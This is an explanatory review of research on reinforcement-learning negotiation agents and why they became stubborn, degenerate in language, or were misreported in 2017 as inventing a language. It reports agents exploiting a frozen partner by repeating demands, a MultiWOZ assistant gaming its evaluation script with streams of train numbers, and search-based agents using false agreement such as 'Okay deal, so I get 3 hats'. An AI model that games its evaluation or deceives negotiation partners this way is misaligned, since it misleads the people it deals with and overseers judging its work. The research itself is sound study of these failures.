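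A model can be more compliant than the people it learned from, even if it has learned their word choices exactly. Suppose people agree to some demand 40% of the time, always starting with "deal", and otherwise make a counter-offer that starts with one of six other words, each used 10% of the time. Squaring these probabilities gives "deal" a weight of 0.16 and the other six words a combined weight of 0.06, so the model agrees about 73% of the time. If the agent makes the same demand three times, the chance that the model has given in is 98%, compared with 78% without squaring.

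The simulated partner also had no way to leave. As Lewis and colleagues describe the procedure, each model ends a conversation by choosing a division that gives every item to one player or the other, with no option for "no deal." A simulated negotiation could fail if the two sides recorded different divisions, but the partner couldn't choose to reject a deal and get nothing, and more walkaways in the human data wouldn't have changed that.

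### When insisting pays

A small model shows why the possibility of leaving matters so much. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any of the experiments. An agent demands a deal worth v points and repeats the demand every turn. Each turn, the partner yields with probability c or leaves with probability w, and otherwise the conversation continues. If V is what insisting is worth on average, then

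$$V = c\,v + (1-c-w)\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = v\,\frac{c}{c+w}$$

If the partner yields with probability c and leaves with probability w in each round, an agent that keeps insisting gets a deal in c/(c+w) of its negotiations. Suppose the agent can insist on 9 points or take a sure compromise worth 6. Insisting is better only if more than two-thirds of the negotiations end in a deal, which requires c to be more than twice w. If the partner yields 30% of the time and leaves 5% of the time, insisting earns an average of 7.7 points. If the partner leaves 20% of the time instead, the average falls to 5.4, and the agent should compromise.

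If the partner never leaves, insisting is worth the full 9 points, however slowly the partner yields. The combined agent from 2017 reached agreement in 94.4% of its negotiations with the simulated partner, which is above the two-thirds threshold, but in only 57.2% of those with people, which is below it. The comparison is rough because the agent sometimes compromised, some failures to agree were probably mistakes, and a real person may not accept a compromise.

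Against a partner that never leaves, insisting is always the better strategy only if waiting has no downside. If the conversation ends after ten demands with nothing for either side, the partner must have more than about a 10% chance of yielding on each turn for insisting to beat the compromise. If each turn of waiting instead takes 10% off the eventual score, that chance must be more than one in six. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* limited conversations to 20 messages, about ten from each side, so its agents took some risk by holding out.

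The discount factor in the 2017 training changes only how much the agent learns from each word. It does not penalize delay by lowering the score of a late deal. If the average score is 6, a 9-point deal reached 45 words after a demand still reinforces that demand, at about a tenth of full strength. If the negotiation fails at that point instead, the discouraging effect on the demand is weakened by the same factor.

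### Agents that found the weakness

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) contains the clearest case of an agent exploiting its partner. The agent was trained on the books-and-hats game with word-level reinforcement learning, which treats every generated word as an action to reward or discourage. As in 2017, the partner was a fixed imitation model, and training also included imitation updates.

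Training raised the agent's average score against the simulated partner from 3.75 to 7.61 points and its agreement rate from 59% to 86%, but the number of different messages it used across 200 test scenarios fell from 109 to five. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent exploited a loophole by insisting on "hat" and "ball" several times until the partner gave in.

This agent averaged about 6.4 points per deal before training and 8.8 after, calculated by dividing its scores by its agreement rates. Insisting got it more deals as well as better ones.

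The partner's negotiations with the untrained agent failed 41% of the time, so it wasn't agreeable in the ordinary sense. The agent exploited the partner's tendency to give in when the agent repeated itself, which an overall agreement rate doesn't measure. The results suggest that a partner can often fail to reach agreement and still teach an agent to insist, as long as insisting works better than anything else the agent tries.

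Five sentences may be enough to name the kinds of item an agent values, but they leave hardly any room to respond to what the partner wants. Another agent, which learned to choose plans instead of words, scored nearly as much against the same partner with far more varied messages, so insisting like this wasn't the only way to do well.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* includes a conversation that shows how little the partner may get. An agent trained with reinforcement learning and its partner, an imitation model, divide two books, one hat and three balls. The agent values each book at 1 point, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. The partner values the books at nothing, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. The agent asks for the balls, the hat and one book. The partner offers it the balls and one book, which would give each side 7 points. The agent replies that it will take the balls and the hat, and the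 partner accepts, which gives the agent 8 points and the partner 0.

| What the agent takes | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and one book (the partner's offer) | 7 | 7 |
| Balls and hat (the deal they made) | 8 | 0 |
| Balls and both books (never proposed) | 8 | 7 |

The agent gained 1 point over the partner's offer, and the partner lost 7. Asking for the second book would have gained the agent the same point without taking any from the partner. But the reward was 8 in either case, so the agent had no reason to prefer the deal that a person might accept. If the partner had refused to give up the hat for nothing, the agent would have learned to tell the two deals apart.

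People do refuse such deals. In another of the printed conversations, the same kind of agent negotiates with a person over two books, two hats and three balls. Each book is worth 3 points to the agent, each hat 2 and each ball 0. For the person, each book and each ball is worth 2 and each hat 0. The agent first asks for the hats and books, which would give it 10 points and the person 6. The person asks for the books instead and offers the rest, which would give each side 4. The agent then demands the balls and books, which would leave the person with 0 points, and the person walks away.

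This person lost no points by rejecting the last demand. Anyone looking after their own score would have had no reason to accept it, so we don't need fairness or anger to explain the refusal. The simulated partner in the other conversation accepted an equally bad deal. Part of the difference between the partner and real people is that the partner doesn't reliably protect its own interests.

The agents also fail when they negotiate with each other. In a third conversation from *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, two copies of the reinforced agent divide one book, two hats and two balls. Each hat is worth 3 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and each ball is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The book is worth 2 to both. The obvious deal gives the first agent both hats and the second both balls, so each scores 6 points, plus 2 more for whichever gets the book. Instead, each agent keeps asking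 for the book and something else until they reach the turn limit, and both score zero, although either could have given up the book and lost 2 points.

In the last printed message, the second agent offers the first agent everything except the book. That leaves the hats and balls, which are exactly what the first agent asked for in its opening message and would have given it 8 points. The printed version leaves out the middle of the conversation, but the agents seem to have deadlocked partly because they had trouble recognising a good offer, not only because both made firm demands.

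*Be Selfish, But Wisely* reports on 388 simulated negotiations for each pairing of its agents. Agents trained in the standard way took advantage of more accommodating agents, but they often failed to reach agreement with partners as uncompromising as themselves, and their average scores in those pairings were extremely low.

### What people do with a bad offer

The last step of the argument assumes that people will leave even when staying would earn them something. Economists have studied this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive amount.

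Many people refuse a deal even when refusing leaves them with nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of the offers. They refused less often when their share was larger or when there was more money to divide. This last effect gives some support to the suspicion that workers in the 2017 test, who could win only a few cents, walked out more readily than people in a real sale would.

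In *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, a brain-imaging experiment, responders refused 44.0% of offers that gave them less than the proposer and 2.81% of the others. The refusal rate for the worse offers also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. The w in the model above therefore depends on both the offer and the person. An agent that makes the same demand of everyone will lose some partners and get less than it could from others.

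Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, tested whether people refuse unfair offers because they are angry or because they want to stop the other side from profiting. Proposers could choose only between an even split and keeping 80%. In half the games, a refusal cost both players their money, and in the other half, the proposer kept their share regardless. Only the responders knew which rule applied, so the proposers couldn't adjust their offers to it.

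Responders refused 33.3% of the 80:20 offers when refusing hurt the proposer, but only 6.5% when it didn't. Yet they reported more anger in the games where they couldn't hurt the proposer. Frowning, measured with electrodes on some responders' faces, didn't predict refusals either. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse offers mainly to punish unfairness or restore equality. Petrowsky and colleagues, by contrast, found that anger explained much of people's pessimism about reaching a deal after a bold opening, but they didn't measure refusals. If Buskens and colleagues are right, politer wording alone would probably not have saved many of the 2017 agents' deals.

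Even so, the greedy proposers did slightly better. Keeping 80% of the money two-thirds of the time averages about 53%, while an even split can never earn more than 50%. People's willingness to leave therefore makes a hard demand unprofitable only when they refuse often enough, just as insisting on 9 in the model fails only once w is more than half of c.

The ultimatum game also differs from Deal or No Deal in having only one offer, so a responder can't refuse it and ask for something better. Responders usually know how much the proposer is keeping, whereas players in Deal or No Deal can't see what the items are worth to the other side. According to *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, experiments that hid the size of the sum from one or both players generally found lower offers and more acceptances. Refusal rates from the standard game may therefore be too high for Deal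 or No Deal.

On the other hand, a long negotiation reveals things that a single offer doesn't. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, people decided whether to accept 2 units out of 10, and the alternatives available to the proposer varied. They refused most often when the proposer could have split the money evenly. Someone who suggests a balanced deal and gets the old demand in reply also knows that the other side passed up an alternative. Even without knowing what anything is worth to their partner, they can see that it hasn't changed its demand.

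The 2017 workers thought they were bargaining with people, and evidence on whether this matters is mixed. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* reports that people refuse significantly fewer offers when they believe they are playing against a computer. But Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Participants were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. A commercial negotiation agent usually bargains on someone's behalf, so telling people it is a program may not make them much more patient with it.

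*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had language models play responders in the same game, with offers ranging from $0 to $10 out of $10. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate. An agent trained against such a responder would learn to offer nothing, whatever that rate was. If the responder accepted half of all offers, keeping the whole $10 would earn $5 on average, while an even split would earn $2.50. A training partner can therefore teach stubbornness even if it rarely agrees, as long as its agreement doesn't depend on the terms.

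*How does AI distribute the pie?* found that some newer models come close to the purely self-interested benchmark, some resemble people, and others offer their opponent more than half. A purely self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so training against one would teach an agent to offer almost nothing. A developer who replaces the 2017 imitation model with a modern language model still needs to check how the new model plays.

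### A habit or a reply to the wrong partner?

Training may have made the 2017 agents hold out against any partner. It may instead have taught them the correct way to respond to their training partner, in which case they failed because that partner was a poor model of people. The evidence fits either explanation.

Changing the training partner helps to test this. If an agent learns to insist because its partner gives in, then the same network with the same reward should learn to concede when its partner doesn't give in. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* trained such an agent against an uncompromising partner, and people walked away from it without a deal less often. Whether an agent rewarded only for its own points becomes stubborn therefore depends on whether its partner lets it profit from stubbornness.

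But the deadlocks show that the finished agents also had something like a habit of insisting on their demands. A negotiator that had only misjudged its partner could correct the mistake after several refusals. The reinforced agents often kept insisting, because their parameters no longer changed and they had practiced little with partners who held firm. The habit wasn't absolute, since the combined agent from 2017 did compromise with some people.

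A more direct test would use pairs of conversations with the same items, values and opening messages. After the agent's first demand, the partner would hesitate in one conversation and threaten to leave in the other. An agent with a flexible strategy should ask for less when the partner threatens to leave. If it made the same demand in both, that would be evidence of a habit, though the agent may have learned it only because no partner in training had ever carried out such a threat.

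Training with both kinds of partner would give the agent a chance to learn the difference. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* reports that training became unstable when an agent had a variety of partners. The paper suggests that conversations in this game may be too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

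## How the language breaks down

Reinforcement learning also changed how the agents wrote. Some began to produce unreadable strings of words, and others came to rely on a few stock sentences. In Facebook's early experiments, pairs of bots seemed to use English words in their own way. Researchers tend to call all of this degeneration, while newspapers called it inventing a language. But garbling, repetition and private codes have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

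### Garbling, repetition and private codes

Zhao and colleagues trained a booking assistant using MultiWOZ, a collection of recorded conversations in which customers ask for things like train times. When one customer wanted to leave on a certain day and arrive by a certain time, the assistant replied that a train was leaving a place on a day, on a day, on a train, and then listed more train numbers. Any reader can spot garbling this clear. Researchers measure it with perplexity or with BLEU, a score for how closely the wording matches what a person wrote at the same point. Perplexity doesn't test the network's own messages, so it helps to read some of those too.

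Repetition is harder to see. One of the agents that He and colleagues trained to haggle opened almost every negotiation with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The sentence is fine, so someone who had only one conversation with the agent might notice nothing odd. Researchers can detect the repetition by counting the different messages across many conversations, or by calculating what share of all messages the few most common ones make up.

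A message in a private code may look like nonsense but still carry information to the partner. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, gave the example of a bot that says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. To test for a code, researchers can train a separate program to guess the sender's hidden values from its messages. If the program does no better than chance, the messages probably contain nothing about those values. If it does better, researchers can check whether the partner uses the information by altering a message and seeing whether the partner's response changes.

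Some damage does not show up in any of these tests. The combined agent's counter-offers were in readable English, but its habit of opening them with "Deal" or "I agree" when it had not agreed frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had picked up a pattern in the human data, where messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end of a negotiation and are rarely followed by more bargaining. Opening with those words therefore seemed to make an offer more likely to succeed.

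### One set of parameters for the move and the words

In the 2017 networks, the same parameters determined both what the agent asked for and whether its sentence was grammatical, whereas a person can reword a demand without changing what they want. The score that drove updates to those parameters depended only on who got which items.

Suppose an agent sometimes writes "I'd like the hat" and sometimes "i hat hat", and its partner gives up the hat equally often either way. The score then favours neither, so chance determines which becomes more common. If the garbled version happens to appear in a high-scoring conversation, the update makes the agent write it more often, and once the other wording is rare, it has few chances to be reinforced. If the partner happens to give in slightly more often to "i hat hat", training will favour the garbled version even without luck.

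Repetition can develop in the same way. The probabilities of all possible messages must add up to one, so a sentence that becomes more likely takes probability away from the others. Varied conversation earns no extra points, so the reward does not counteract this shift.

Word meanings can drift further when both agents learn than when one is a frozen imitation model. The frozen model has learned from human text that "hat" refers to the hat, so an agent that used the word for the balls would tend to get the wrong items. That gives the agent a reason to keep the word's meaning, though not the grammar around it. When both agents learn, "hat" can come to mean the balls without either agent doing worse, as long as they change together. Neither agent then keeps the other's language close to English, which is why Lewis and colleagues froze the partner after their first attempts. A frozen partner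 can't learn a new shared code, but an agent can still garble its sentences or repeat itself when talking to one.

### What the experiments measured

The table summarises four experiments with word-level reinforcement learning, all on small recurrent networks.

| Experiment | Other side during training | Imitation updates mixed in | Change in language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, books and hats (2017) | Frozen imitation model | One for every four reinforcement updates | Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 |
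| He and colleagues, CraigslistBargain (2018) | Frozen imitation model | None described | The three commonest sentences made up 81.6% to 100% of messages |
| Zhao and colleagues, books and hats (2019) | Frozen imitation model | One for every four reinforcement updates | Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23 |
| Zhao and colleagues, MultiWOZ (2019) | Recorded customers | None | Perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11 |

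The damage in 2017 was mild. The increase in perplexity means that a human message of average length, 7.6 words, became about 40% less likely under the reinforced network. Reinforcement learning did no harm by a second measure, for which Lewis and colleagues had each network rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a given point in a conversation. The message the person actually sent ranked 518th on average for the reinforced network and 522nd for the imitation model.

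Zhao and colleagues mixed in imitation updates at the same rate, but their agent's perplexity rose much further, and the agent ended up with only five different messages. The networks and training settings differed, so the 2017 results don't show that one imitation update in five is generally enough.

He et al. rewarded one agent for getting a good price, another for reaching a deal that treated both sides equally, and a third for keeping the conversation going. The three most common sentences made up 81.6% of the price agent's messages and 100% of the other two agents' messages. The repetition therefore doesn't depend on rewarding a good price, since the agent trained to be fair repeated itself too.

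In a conversation about a fitness tracker, the third agent's sentences have little to do with the situation. The seller asks how the buyer is, and the agent answers "i am." It then says that the tracker, which it has presumably never seen, is "in good condition condition". It adds that this sounds good, and repeats both remarks. When the seller repeats the price of $60, the agent says it can go that low, although it is the buyer.

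Workers on Mechanical Turk rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. On CraigslistBargain, people scored 4.3, the word-level imitation model 3.0, and the three reinforced agents between 1.7 and 1.9. However, bad writing didn't necessarily stop people from making a deal with an agent. The agent trained for long conversations reached a deal 85% of the time, more often than the imitation model at 75%, because it gave nearly everything away. The agent trained for a good price reached a deal 31% of the time. These two reinforced agents wrote about equally badly, so the difference in their deal rates must come mainly from what they demanded.

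In the books-and-hats game, the agent trained for fairness scored a respectable 3.2, while the other two agents trained with reinforcement learning scored 1.7 and 1.6. Its offers were mostly reasonable and people accepted them at once, so the conversations were short and natural. Repetition does little harm when people accept the first offer, and they may not notice it.

In the MultiWOZ experiment, which involved no bargaining, Zhao and colleagues had the network write each of the assistant's replies in a recorded conversation. They scored the whole conversation by whether the replies gave the customer all the information requested. The customer's messages came from the recording, regardless of what the network wrote. Training raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, close to the human assistants' 82%. But the BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4, and perplexity more than quadrupled.

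Zhao and colleagues found that the network had learned to fool the evaluation script by producing a stream of names, times and train numbers. The script checked for the requested details and ignored the text between them. The replies would have confused a real customer, but no customer read them. So word-level reinforcement learning can ruin an agent's language without any conflict of interest or a second agent that learns, as long as garbled text can score well.

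### What it costs to stay close to English

The remedy of 2017, mixing in imitation updates, amounts to pursuing two goals at once:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{human}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score r(x) over conversations x that the agent produces. The second is higher when the network gives a higher probability to conversations between people. The weight λ stands for the frequency and size of the imitation updates. In 2017, only one in every five updates was an imitation update, but it used a learning rate of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a reinforcement update, so imitation may have had more than a fifth of the total effect on the network.

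Zhao and colleagues used much less imitation learning on MultiWOZ, with one imitation update for every hundred reinforcement updates. The assistant produced readable replies again, such as giving a train's departure time and offering to book a ticket. Perplexity and BLEU both improved, but the success rate could no longer rise as high.

To show this trade-off, Zhao and colleagues plotted the best score each agent reached without exceeding a given perplexity. Their word-level agents could score higher only if perplexity rose. Agents that learned which plan to follow, and left the wording to a part of the network that reinforcement learning didn't change, avoided most of this increase.

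Another weakness of imitation updates is that they train the network on messages from human conversations and don't evaluate the messages the agent writes in its own. An agent can therefore still predict human messages fairly well while sending its partner the same five sentences.

Training for current language models more often uses a penalty on the agent's own text. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract points when the agent writes something that the reference model finds unlikely:

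$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Here p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the text, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. If training worked perfectly, the agent would end up with

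$$p^*(x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

so each message keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose a readable message earns 6 points and a garbled one earns 7, and the reference model writes the readable one 999 times out of 1,000. With β at 1, the agent writes the garbled message about 0.3% of the time, so it gives up almost all of the extra point. With β at 0.1, it writes the garbled message about 96% of the time and earns nearly all of the extra point.

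The formula would treat the second message the same way if it were a clever trade in perfect English that people rarely think of, because the penalty depends on how unusual a message is. The penalty also holds the agent to the starting model's other habits, including a tendency to accept whatever the partner asks for. A strong penalty may therefore make an agent less stubborn as well as more readable, for reasons unrelated to good bargaining.

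This penalty is much better at preventing nonsense than at preventing an agent from falling back on a common sentence. An agent that always sends one message loses β times the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to that message. The loss is 2.3β for a message with a probability of one in ten, and 13.8β for a garbled message with a probability of one in a million. A developer who uses the penalty therefore still needs to count the different messages the agent sends.

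### When selfish agents have nothing to tell each other

Keeping agents close to English assumes that they have something to communicate. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, using agents that started with no language. Two agents learned by reinforcement to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The number of turns varied between four and ten so that neither agent could wait for the last turn and make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

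The agents could have up to two communication channels. One showed the partner the exact split on offer, which was binding if the partner accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding and which the partner couldn't check. Economists call such messages cheap talk. When the first channel was closed, an agent could still accept its partner's latest offer without seeing it. Agents in selfish pairs each earned only their own points, while agents in prosocial pairs each earned the pair's total.

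The table shows how much of the highest possible joint score each pair reached.

| Agents | No messages | Symbols only | Visible offers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 93% | 92% |

Selfish agents did not benefit from exchanging symbols. When they could communicate only through symbols, one agent or the other, at random, claimed the entire pile. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were. Cao and colleagues trained a program to guess from the messages how much each agent valued the items. It was right 21% of the time for one selfish agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% for guessing without any information.

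In the prosocial pairs, the same test gave 26% for the agent that moved first and 81% for the one that moved second. The second agent was telling the first how much it valued the items, and the first used this to propose a split. Their messages were a private code in the full sense, although they improved the joint score by only 4 percentage points over sending no messages.

Cao and colleagues relate this to a 1982 analysis of cheap talk by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In that analysis, messages carry less information as the two sides' interests move apart, and none beyond a certain point. A selfish agent that wants the cherries gains by overstating their value, so its partner learns to ignore the claim, and the agent then has no reason to make it. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games between the same agents would help, because an agent could punish a partner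 whose messages had proved false.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes a 2019 experiment with a similar negative result for selfish agents in a different kind of game. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) also treats cooperation as crucial for communication to arise, but reports that competition between teams can improve the codes teammates use with each other.

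Cao's result doesn't rule out that Facebook's selfish bots developed a code. Agents in Cao's game could complete a deal without understanding any messages, but Facebook's bots had to record matching splits based only on their conversation. Even selfish bots therefore shared an interest in making clear who was taking what, though not in being honest about how much they valued the items.

### The bots that Facebook was said to have shut down

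In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two bots because they had invented their own language. The story grew out of the experiments in which both bots were learning. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from The Atlantic, quotes a sample conversation. Bob writes lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times, and barely varies this from turn to turn.

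By late July, the coverage had become alarmed. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) describes a Telegraph headline saying that Facebook had shut down the robots after they invented a language, and many reports suggesting that the company was afraid of them. Batra responded in a Facebook post on July 31, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes him as calling the coverage "clickbaity" and pointing out that research on agents that invent languages goes back decades.

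The fact-checking site Snopes asked Lewis about the claim, and he replied, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He explained that some early experiments had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations they were using words in ways that people wouldn't. The headlines had a small basis in fact, since the team did stop those experiments, but it did so because it wanted bots that could talk to people. It then used established techniques to keep later bots to English.

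It is harder to tell whether the bots really had a language. Lewis told Snopes that they had a simple one "in some sense", and Kahn translates Bob's line as a request for three items, with the rest going to Alice. The number of times Bob writes "i" varies between turns, which would fit a code for quantities. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. But two bots can record the same split without understanding each other if both have learned a fixed rule, such as giving the hats to whoever speaks first.

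Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, was more doubtful. In a Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he compared the conversation to what Google Translate then produced when users fed it nonsense. On that view, Alice's line came from a network stuck in a loop, in which "to" makes "me" likely and "me" makes "to" likely again. He called the episode "an experimental accident" and thought it was unclear whether the bots' messages had anything like the word and sentence structure of a human language.

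Both readings could be partly right if Bob's messages contain a count and Alice's are only noise. A test that changed how many times Bob writes "i" and checked whether Alice records a different split would help show which reading is right, but the researchers described no such test in their statements to the press. Kahn also claimed that the bots arrived at their language because it was the most efficient way to negotiate, which goes beyond this evidence. Alice uses about twenty words to say something about the balls, and an agent loses no points for using extra words.

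The spokesperson also said that after the researchers adjusted the model, some bots kept to understandable English but developed bad negotiating strategies.

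## Lookahead search makes demands harder

Dialogue rollouts change only which message the agent sends, whereas reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters. In Lewis and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning had the best overall score with people. But rollouts use a model to simulate the partner's replies, and the simulated partner conceded too easily.

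### From ten drafts to one message

Before each turn, the agent goes through five steps:

1. The network writes ten candidate messages, drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. It continues the conversation to the end five times after each candidate, writing both its own later messages and the partner's replies. One turn therefore takes 50 simulated conversations.
3. For each finished conversation, it predicts who gets which items and adds up the points for its own share.
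4. It multiplies those points by the probability it gives to that split, because both players score zero if their records differ.
5. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the message with the highest average.

In symbols, the value of a candidate message u and the choice u* are

$$R(u)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(o)\,p_\theta(o\mid x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r(o_s)\,p_\theta(o_s\mid x_s),\qquad u^*=\arg\max_{u}\,R(u)$$

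where x_s is the s-th simulated conversation that contains u, o_s is the most likely split at the end of it, and r(o_s) is what that split is worth to the agent. A deal worth 8 points counts as 7.2 if the network is 90% sure of the split, but only as 4 if the wording leaves it 50% sure. The rule therefore favours clear agreements as well as profitable ones.

The network can write both sides of the conversation because imitation trained it to predict the partner's words as well as its own. But it predicts them with the agent's item values as input, not the partner's. The simulated partner has no values of its own. It tends to say what people usually said at that point in a conversation, and like the partner in training, it can't leave the negotiation.

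### A wrong partner and a lucky sample

Suppose the agent can either propose a compromise that is sure to earn it 6 points or demand 9. In four of the five simulations the partner gives in to the demand, and in the fifth the agent scores 0. The demand appears to earn an average of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 points, so the agent sends it. If real people accept the demand half the time and otherwise leave, it earns an average of only 4.5 points, less than the compromise.

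More simulations wouldn't fix this. Five thousand of them would only measure more precisely how often the imitation model gives in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove a limit on the damage a wrong partner model can do to such an estimate. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\big|V_{\text{simulated}}-V_{\text{real}}\big|\;\le\;\sum_{h}\epsilon_h$$

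where the sum runs over the partner's remaining turns, and ε_h is the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of replies at turn h. In the example, the model puts acceptance at 80% when it is really 50%, so ε is 0.3 at a single turn. On a ten-point scale, that allows an error of up to 3 points, and the actual error is 2.7. An error of only 0.1 at each of five turns would allow the estimate to be off by 5 points. Long negotiations therefore need a better partner model than short ones.

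The other source of error is luck, which would remain even if the partner model were perfect. Suppose people and the simulated partner both accept the demand for 9 exactly half the time. Nine of the ten drafts make that demand and the tenth offers the compromise. A demand scores higher than the compromise if the simulated partner accepts it in at least four of five simulations, which has a 19% chance. With nine such drafts, there is an 85% chance that at least one scores higher and the agent sends a demand, although each demand is worth 4.5 on average and the compromise is worth 6.

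Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select an overestimate. This favours hard demands, because the results of an all-or-nothing demand vary widely, which makes it more likely to look good by chance. Running fifty simulations per draft instead of five would cut the 85% to about 7%.

### What search did to agreement with people

The imitation model reached agreement with people 76.5% of the time. Search alone lowered that rate by 4.4 percentage points, reinforcement learning alone by 9.2, and the two together by 19.3, which is 5.7 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

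Search and training plausibly make each other worse because the combined agent uses the reinforced network to simulate the rest of the conversation. It therefore compares its draft messages in simulations where it rarely backs down and its partner usually does.

The numbers aren't enough to confirm this without confidence intervals or sample sizes. With 100 conversations per agent, the extra 5.7 points would have a standard error of about 9. Even with 1,000 per agent, they would be only about two standard errors from zero. The 4.4-point loss from search alone could also easily be due to chance if the samples were that small.

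Search seems to have made the agents bargain harder, and both closed fewer deals with people. Their overall scores still rose, from 4.7 to 5.2 for the imitation network and from 4.3 to 4.6 for the reinforced one. With search but no reinforcement learning, the agent's average score on completed deals rose by 0.9 points while the partner's fell by only 0.2, so much of the gain seems to have come from better trades. These averages leave out the people who refused to make a deal.

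The gains with people were still much smaller than those against the simulated partner, where search added 1.9 points to the imitation network's overall score and 1.2 to the reinforced network's. With people it added 0.5 and 0.3, about a quarter as much.

Search also made the agents' choices less like people's. When Lewis and colleagues had the agents rank human messages, the imitation network ranked the message the person had actually sent 522nd on average without rollouts and 844th with them. The combined agent ranked it 860th. The imitation network's parameters were the same with and without rollouts, so the drop from 522nd to 844th comes from choosing messages by their expected points, not from a loss of English.

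### "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats"

One tactic that search selected was false agreement. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) gives an example in which one side offers two hats and the other replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". The reply sounds like a restatement of the offer but changes it. Yarats and Lewis found this behaviour only in agents that used rollouts, though they don't report how often it occurred.

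The scoring rule helps explain why. Because the network has learned that words of agreement usually end the bargaining, it predicts that the conversation will soon finish with the split the message describes. If the simulated partner doesn't object to the third hat, the draft looks profitable and certain to end in a deal. The network may draft such a message only occasionally, but search is likely to pick it if it is one of the ten candidates.

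Yarats and Lewis report that the tactic works on their models, but a person can read the message and notice the extra hat. The tactic exploits a gap in the partner model that is unrelated to how much the partner is willing to concede, so it could still work on a simulated partner that conceded less.

### Drafts that differ in more than wording

Searching over ten drafts helps little if all ten ask for the same items. To avoid this, Yarats and Lewis trained a network to sort messages by what tended to follow them in the conversation, using 50 learned codes for each set of items. Their agent first picks several different codes and then writes one message for each. The table compares this method with ordinary rollouts in negotiations between programs.

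| Agent | Score against an agent without rollouts | Score against an agent with ordinary rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| No rollouts | 5.08 | 4.91 |
| Ordinary rollouts | 7.81 | 6.57 |
| Varied rollouts | 8.41 | 7.36 |

The 95% confidence intervals are within 0.19 points, so the advantage of varied drafts is reliable for these partners. Ordinary search added 2.73 points against a partner that didn't search but only 1.66 against one that did, which fits the view that search helps partly because the partner gives in easily. Yet the agent that didn't search scored only slightly less against a searcher (4.91) than against another agent that didn't search (5.08). Most of the searcher's extra points therefore seem to have come from deals that the pair would otherwise have missed, not from its partner's share.

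A printed negotiation between the two kinds of searching agent shows the hard bargaining and the trade. They divide a book, a hat and four balls. The agent with varied rollouts values the book at 9, the hat at 1 and the balls at 0. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 1 and the book at 0. The first agent twice demands the book and the hat. When the partner says it needs the hat or there will be no deal, the first agent replies "Then no deal." The partner keeps talking, and the first agent gives up the hat and finishes with 9 points to its partner's 10.

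The first agent risked a 9-point deal to gain one more point. If a refusal would have ended the negotiation, holding out made sense only if the partner was more than 90% likely to agree. The threat "Then no deal" appears to carry no risk in simulations where partners never leave, but a person might have taken it literally.

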